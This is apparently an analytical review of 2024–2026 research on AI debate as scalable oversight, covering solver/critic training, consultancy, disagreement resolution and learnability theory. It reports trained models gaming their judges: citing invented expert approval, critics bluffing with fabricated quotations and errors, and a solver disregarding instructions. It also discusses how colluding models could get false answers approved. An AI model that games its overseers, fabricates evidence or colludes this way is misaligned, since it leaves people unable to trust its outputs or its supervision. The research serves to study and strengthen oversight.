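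In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 might or might not remain, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives. If *k* older letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the correct total is 704. The solver followed its mistake with a long series of invented remarks approving the answer, and the judge accepted the answer.

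With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same habit of imitating the judge. The judge's coefficient stayed steady for much longer. Accuracy rose more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

This stability may matter more than peak accuracy. Without true answers to check against, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and because the reward keeps rising, training would still seem to be going well. A developer using the lone judge could easily train past the peak and end up with a worse model.

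The peaks themselves were fairly close.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Lone judge | 72.63% |
| Judge and critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Training on true answers scored 77.30, debate scored 74.74, and the lone judge scored 72.63. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points separating the lone judge from training on true answers, or about 45%.

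That percentage is imprecise. If the published margins of error are ordinary 95% intervals, debate could have recovered anywhere from about 17% to 74% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics understate the uncertainty, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The experiment also had only one run with true answers, compared with three under the lone judge and four with a critic. However, using true answers to find each run's peak favors the lone judge, because a developer without those answers would probably miss its peak.

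The runs also differed in their training settings, which complicates the comparison. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the solver. The solver may have taken longer to hack the judge partly because it was learning more slowly overall. Slower learning can't easily explain the solver's higher accuracy, but a lone-judge run at the lower learning rate would be a useful check.

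The researchers matched solvers and critics from different points in training to see whether either was still improving. The solver seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run and the critic after about 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then lose to opponents who lie. They could not explain why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with true answers.

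### Why tricks spread so easily

When rewards were based on true answers, the policy earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was far smaller when a judge supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on only a fifth of the problems, and concluded that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does.

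The suggested explanation is that a judge may make the same mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A method for counting typing orders won't help with a geometry problem, but citing an invented expert's approval might persuade the judge on both. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

Two attempts to fix the problem without a critic failed. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which was meant to let a correct solution expose an incorrect one. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the ordinary lone judge, because the judge often based its choice on something other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and fell sooner, perhaps because the format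 took some of the solver's effort.

In preliminary runs, a frozen critic, which does not train alongside the solver, did no better than the lone judge and sometimes did worse. Allowing draws didn't help either. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train with the solver, but they report few details of these runs.

### A weaker judge and misleading players

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both the critic and the reply, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the normal judge did with only a critic.

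The normal judge gained nothing from the extra speech, just as Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing with untrained models. A reply seems to be most useful when the judge can't check the criticism without help. Without a reply, the weakened judge often fell for bluffs. The critic invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capital letters. When the solver could reply, the solver became just as aggressive, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

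In another test, the researchers told the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. At first it did so, and sometimes revealed this by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. About a fifth of the way through the run with only a judge, the solver had learned to ignore the instruction, and it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as a solver with normal instructions. Accuracy also recovered with a critic, and the judge was again better protected than without one.

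The researchers also paired the weakened judge with a critic told to mislead. The critic made up arithmetic errors in correct solutions, and training didn't stop it from doing so. The judge made worse decisions as a result, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as with an ordinary critic.

Solving the problem was probably easier than inventing a wrong solution that would fool the judge, so the solver had a reason to abandon its instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive and has its own reasons to continue. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. In the post, they add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Players that were already badly misaligned might cooperate to fool the judge, so the method depends on starting with models that don't cooperate in this way.

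In the last of these tests, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned to judge solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

A critic may therefore identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. The task also differs from ordinary debate, where the critic gets no reward for defending a correct solution and only has to attack.

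### Critics that hack the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long criticisms. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

The critic has an advantage because it responds to a finished solution. It can choose the objection that looks most damaging, while the solver has to write a solution that will withstand any objection. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all brought the game close enough to balance for training to work. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

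The limit applied only to the visible criticism, so the critic could reason privately for as long as it needed. In one example, the solver needed a cubic equation to have three real roots but checked only a condition on its derivative. That condition ensures that the curve turns twice, but the curve may still cross zero only once. The critic explained this within 100 words, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. A subtler error might take far more than 100 words to explain, so a strict limit could stop the critic from exposing it.

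Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. The usual prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but it earned more when the judge rejected a solution, and it eventually almost stopped confirming them. It ended up behaving like a critic told from the start to attack. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these rarely persuaded the judge in a majority of its verdicts.

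Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't care what the critic does if the solver ends up giving correct answers. This is reasonable up to a point, because the solver learns from the difference in reward between its better and worse answers. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an aggressive critic reduces these rates to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but a right answer still has three times the expected reward of a wrong one. But if the critic could win every time, right and wrong answers would earn the same reward and the solver would have nothing to learn from.

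A developer could notice that kind of collapse without knowing any true answers, because the critic would win nearly every exchange. It would be harder to notice a critic that won half the time by attacking correct solutions instead of incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues could check for this only because they knew the true answers.

The choice of mathematics also limits the result in other ways. The researchers scored only final answers, not the reasoning behind them, which made the judge's work harder. Even if the critic found a real error, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right anyway, which could require the judge to solve the problem. In the sum of eight numbers, by contrast, finding one false subtotal was enough to settle the dispute.

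Tasks without a definite answer may be harder, since a judge could have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. For such tasks, the post suggests training with small models and measuring the results with a stronger judge. That would be informative, but the stronger judge might be fooled too. In the Meta and Yale study, policies trained against small judges learned tricks that also worked on the large judge used to evaluate them.

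### Why other experiments had different results

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against a judge before the DeepMind study, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer. At each turn the model wrote two speeches. The researchers estimated how confident each speech would leave the judge in the model's answer, then trained the model to be more likely to produce the more successful one. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates.

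After debate training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often. Training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. The debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants learned to quote less and repeat themselves more. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks specific to one judge.

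The opponent's replies contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy.

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Consultants for each answer, judged separately, with the scores combined | 72% |
| Consultants for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Letting the judge see both cases accounts for 7 of the 9 points between the first row and the last, even though the consultants never saw each other's arguments. Most of the benefit therefore came from having evidence for both answers. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge could already see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden story to quote. Arnesen and colleagues also measured something different, because their debaters could not choose what to defend. Training could improve the judge's verdicts but could not teach the debaters to give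 better answers.

Kenton and colleagues compare their work more closely with another 2026 experiment, which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve and criticise mathematics problems under a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to criticise solutions harshly whether or not they were correct, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two speeches, it sometimes approved the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

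Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model's problems came from an easier collection, and that it could already solve most of them and judge solutions well. The researchers had to restrict the model's reasoning to make the task difficult. If most solutions are correct, an honest critic has few real errors to find, while a dishonest one has many correct solutions to attack. The Gemini policy still had a lot to learn in both roles.

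The word limits may be at least as important. The Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge before the researchers imposed them, so the two experiments agree more than their main results suggest. In both, a critic rewarded only for rejection learned to overwhelm a weak judge when allowed to write enough. Carro and colleagues consider debate promising for training but list preventing players from exploiting the judge as an open problem.

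A third experiment from 2026 casts doubt on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, imitated training by choosing the best of many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each, and a weaker Qwen model scored every pair. The researchers could then favour the criticisms that lowered the scores most and the solutions that still scored well after being criticised.

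A critic can help the judge pick the right solution. Suppose the judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.7, so the wrong one wins. If the critic's strongest criticisms lower those scores to 0.2 and 0.5, the right one wins instead. Changing how many samples each player can choose from shows how much each player's optimisation contributes.

The group tested 28 questions involving programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the lone judge's score made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. But choosing the most damaging criticism instead of a random one barely changed the solver's accuracy on any of the three tasks. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with proofs. A follow-up found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms helped a great deal, while looking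 for the most damaging one generally added little. The critic may therefore have helped mainly by letting the judge evaluate each solution several times.

The post's example of a better criticism contains an error of its own. A program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. The simplest case that exposes its error is a line of three points, starting from the middle. The first move reaches one end. Each two-move trip back through the middle then has an even chance of reaching the other end, so two trips are needed on average, for a total of five moves. The program's formula gives six. The weaker criticism also calculated six and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The stronger criticism correctly rejected the program and reduced the judge's figure to zero, but the counterexample it presented as definitive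 gave the answer as four, which is also wrong.

Arcadia Alignment's result seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that frozen critics don't help. One possible explanation is that sampling can only select from solutions an untrained model would already write. It also applies fairly mild pressure, since the best of ten draws from a pool of 50 is the best in the whole pool only 18% of the time. A solver in reinforcement learning can learn to use a rare trick on every problem, as the solver under DeepMind's lone judge did. A fixed critic may handle ordinary errors well but fail to counter a trick that developed after it stopped learning. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't show tricks spreading from one question to another, and that critic training might matter once a solver has learned to beat a fixed critic.

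The evidence on both sides is limited. DeepMind's frozen-critic runs were preliminary, and Arcadia Alignment used few questions and a judge that answered without reasoning. Comparing a fixed critic with a learning one in a full training run, under the same word limit, would help settle the question. The comparison would also be useful in practice, because a fixed critic can't learn to hack the judge.

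Debate's theoretical guarantees depend on rules for dividing a claim into parts, but the players in all these experiments argued freely, without such rules. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did use them, training two 1-billion-parameter Llama models to play prover-estimator debate about long stories. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size was not the only reason for the failure, and that ordinary training may not reach the equilibrium the theory describes. But even before training, their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the models may have been too small to play the game properly.

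## Cooperation in place of opposition

A critic rewarded for winning can gain by attacking right answers as well as wrong ones, and Google DeepMind's critics learned to attack both. Two papers from 2026 examine whether the models need to be opponents. One tests a procedure in which models discuss a disagreement and may change their positions. The other is a theoretical analysis of how quickly cooperating and opposed debaters learn what a judge counts as correct.

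### Talking until the models agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves instead of ruling on it.

1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning, lists every specific point of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on it.
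3. Each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasoning again.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads their final answers and reasoning. It can accept a shared answer, override it, or choose between two different ones.

In the paper's example, the models have to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and pick the correct intermediate result from a list. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the right choice is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 initially chose 3/7, while GPT-4o chose 6 and offered 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. On the first turn, after reading each other's reasoning, the models swapped answers. Claude now rejected its original solution as too complicated. On the second turn, both switched back. On the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 and Claude kept it, so the discussion ended with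 the right answer. If GPT-4o had kept 6 on the first turn, the two would have agreed on that wrong answer.

### What the judge contributed

The experiment used 620 questions from three difficult collections: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 academic disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (over 100 subjects). Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B were the judges. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In "double consultancy", each model wrote five arguments for its answer without seeing the other model's arguments.

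| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model of the pair, alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore did not help these judges choose. Gemma-3-4B mostly favoured the first argument in Carro and colleagues' study. A judge that always did so would score exactly 50% in this one, because the researchers averaged over both orders. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of questions, judge and pair, and eight of those differences were statistically clear. On average, though, it did slightly worse than taking the stronger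 model's answer.

Jiang and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a subset where each model was initially right about half the time, so deferring to one of them would gain nothing. Averaged over the twelve combinations, disagreement resolution scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. The discussion therefore did more than let the stronger model win. But disagreement resolution was about 71% accurate on GPQA and only 43% on Humanity's Last Exam, so on the hardest questions the wrong answer prevailed more often than the right one.

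The judge had very little to do with these results. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 607 of the 619 completed discussions ended in agreement, and it accepted the shared answer 605 times. The published accuracy figures imply that it gave 229 wrong answers, of which at least 215 were false agreements it had accepted. Jiang and colleagues explain the judge's small role with a formula that, leaving out small corrections, is

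accuracy ≈ *P*(both models end up right) + *q* × *P*(they still disagree),

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side. If the models still disagree only 2% of the time, *q* hardly matters. The paper presents this as an advantage when the judge is weak, and when the researchers tried stronger judges with the first pair, debate did about 3 points better. But a judge whose ability hardly matters is also hardly supervising. The procedure mostly pools what two models know, much like the multi-agent debate that Choi and colleagues studied.

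The models' stated confidence would not have helped a judge much either. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 0.75, a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, then measured the squared difference between confidence and outcome. They report that the models were well calibrated when they were right (0.07 to 0.14) and badly calibrated when they were wrong (0.41 to 0.55). A model that always said "high" would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so the models were evidently almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

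### Sharing evidence without having to agree

Models can cooperate without aiming for agreement. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for mistakes in GPT-4's responses under instructions to compete, seek consensus or collaborate. Each collaborating model had to supply evidence the other had missed, concede the other's correct points and look for weaknesses in its own claims, but the two could go on disagreeing. One model of the pair then acted as judge.

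They scored each method from 0 to 100 with F2, a measure that penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. Over ten runs with each of four pairs, average scores were 79–84 for collaboration, 77–82 for consensus and 43–71 for competition. When a strong model sought consensus with a weaker one, it often gave up a correct judgement. In two evenly matched pairs, collaboration scored 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than the better model did alone. When GPT-4o-mini collaborated with a much weaker partner, it scored 1.5 points lower than it did alone.

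The paper also proves that collaboration is at least as good as competition, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. It compares the worst equilibrium of the competitive game with the best equilibrium of the collaborative one. It also defines the collaborators' goal as giving the judge information about the true answer, which a developer can't directly reward without knowing that answer.

### Learning the judge's standard

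None of these experiments trained the models. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner ask how debaters could learn the right answers. In each round, one debater, the proposer, predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question. The proposer and a responder then give arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a range of standards the judge might be using but not which one it actually uses, and they never see the correct answer. The paper defines the correct answer as the one that the proposer could defend against every reply under the judge's real standard. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake even if the judge accepts it.

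A single verdict may reveal very little about the correct answer, because the debaters may have happened to choose arguments that mislead the judge. Suppose each debater can choose between two arguments, and on every question one of the four combinations misleads the judge. The correct answer is the same every time, but the debaters know neither the answer nor the misleading combination. If they choose their arguments at random, to test the judge rather than to win, each verdict has a three in four chance of being right. By always predicting the answer that most earlier verdicts gave, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue.

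When debaters are opposed, trying to win can be a poor guide for the responder. Some proposers are unbeatable, so in the worst case every responder strategy loses every round, and a lazy strategy looks as good as a careful one. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses the responder could have avoided. They prove that the total number of mistakes is at most the proposer's losses plus these avoidable losses. In one of their examples, debaters who minimise only their worst-case losses can be wrong in a quarter of rounds on average, while those who use the new measure make at most 1.5 mistakes in total.

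Even with this measure, opposed debaters fail in some cases where cooperating ones succeed. The proof uses an example in which the judge always answers one special question correctly, whatever the debaters say. The answer to every other question is "no", but the proposer is sure of winning only if it picks the right one of two arguments, and nothing it learns from one question helps with the next. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they always predict "no" on the other questions and learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it.

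An opposed proposer can't avoid losing half the time when every question is new. Guessing at random on the special question also loses half the time, so it doesn't make the worst case worse. A proposer that minimizes only its worst-case losses may therefore keep guessing, and if the special question comes up in every round, it will be wrong half the time forever.

The paper's introduction says that opposed debaters can't learn in such cases, which overstates the theorem. A proposer that remembered the first verdict on the special question would have the same worst case and would make at most one mistake. The theorem shows that playing well by this measure doesn't guarantee learning, but it leaves open whether opponents trained in the usual way would learn.

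### When some verdicts are wrong

The second main result is about a judge who sometimes errs, and it applies even to debaters who cooperate. Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and the debaters could mention any of 12 pieces of evidence. The judge says "no" until somebody mentions one particular piece, which is convincing only if the right answer is "yes". A "no" verdict may therefore mean only that the debaters haven't mentioned that piece yet.

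If each debater mentions one new piece per round, they get through all 12 in six rounds. If they alternate between predicting "yes" and "no" until then, they make three mistakes and none afterwards. Let *d* be the smallest number of mistakes that debaters can guarantee when the judge never errs. In this example, *d* is 3.

If the judge may wrongly say "no" up to *k* times after hearing the decisive evidence, the debaters have to mention each piece of evidence *k* + 1 times before ruling it out. The same approach then leads to 3(*k* + 1) mistakes, or 33 if *k* is 10. Lechner and colleagues prove that in cases like this every strategy makes at least about *d* × *k* mistakes on average, which is 30 here. They also give a strategy that averages at most 16*dk* mistakes, whatever standards the judge might be using.

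Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction. If *k* of the labels are wrong, a good method makes about *k* mistakes plus a number that grows more slowly than *k*, so if 1% of labels are wrong, the learner's error rate eventually approaches 1%. In the debate setting, if *d* is 10, a judge that gives 100 wrong verdicts in 4,000 rounds (2.5%) can cause the debaters to make about 1,000 mistakes (25%).

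The scheme in the earlier example with four combinations of arguments can fail completely. If the judge gives the wrong answer in a third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say, the verdict matches the correct answer with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then contain no information about the correct answer, so the debaters can only guess.

These are worst cases, in which the judge's wrong verdicts fall where they do the most damage. A real judge's errors might be more scattered, but reinforcement learning pushes models towards a judge's systematic errors, so developers can't count on the damage staying small.

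### Agreeing on a falsehood

Both papers assume good faith. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. In Lechner and colleagues' theory, cooperating debaters argue "for the sake of the argument" and act as a single learner whose only goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, so the theory doesn't cover debaters with other goals.

Debate's zero-sum reward is meant to prevent collusion between models. Suppose two models both want a faulty program approved. Under disagreement resolution, they only have to agree, and the judge will almost certainly accept their answer. In a debate, either could earn more reward by exposing the fault, but this incentive works only if they care more about winning than about getting the program approved. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version of market making, later copies of the model are supposed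 to expose such collusion.

Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would harm debate and disagreement resolution to a similar extent, but they didn't test this with a model that tried to get a false answer accepted. In their closest experiment, they told one model to put agreement ahead of the truth, and accuracy on GPQA was almost unchanged.

Opposition is less useful when models miss the same errors, because a critic can't expose an error it doesn't detect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know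 Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Disagreement resolution can't catch such errors if both models start with the same wrong answer, because they have no disagreement to discuss. The 620 test questions excluded these cases. A debate would at least reward a model for looking for a flaw in the shared answer.

A scheme can let models change their positions and still keep some opposition between them. Irving and colleagues suggested using a new pair of debaters at each step and having the judge decide which of the two made the more useful statement. A later debater would then have no reason to defend an earlier one's mistake. However, the judge would have to assess statements made in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than deciding who won. Another option would be to let two models resolve what disagreements they can,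 then reward a third for finding a flaw in the answer they agree on. Such a critic could have challenged the more than 200 false agreements in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which did not include one.
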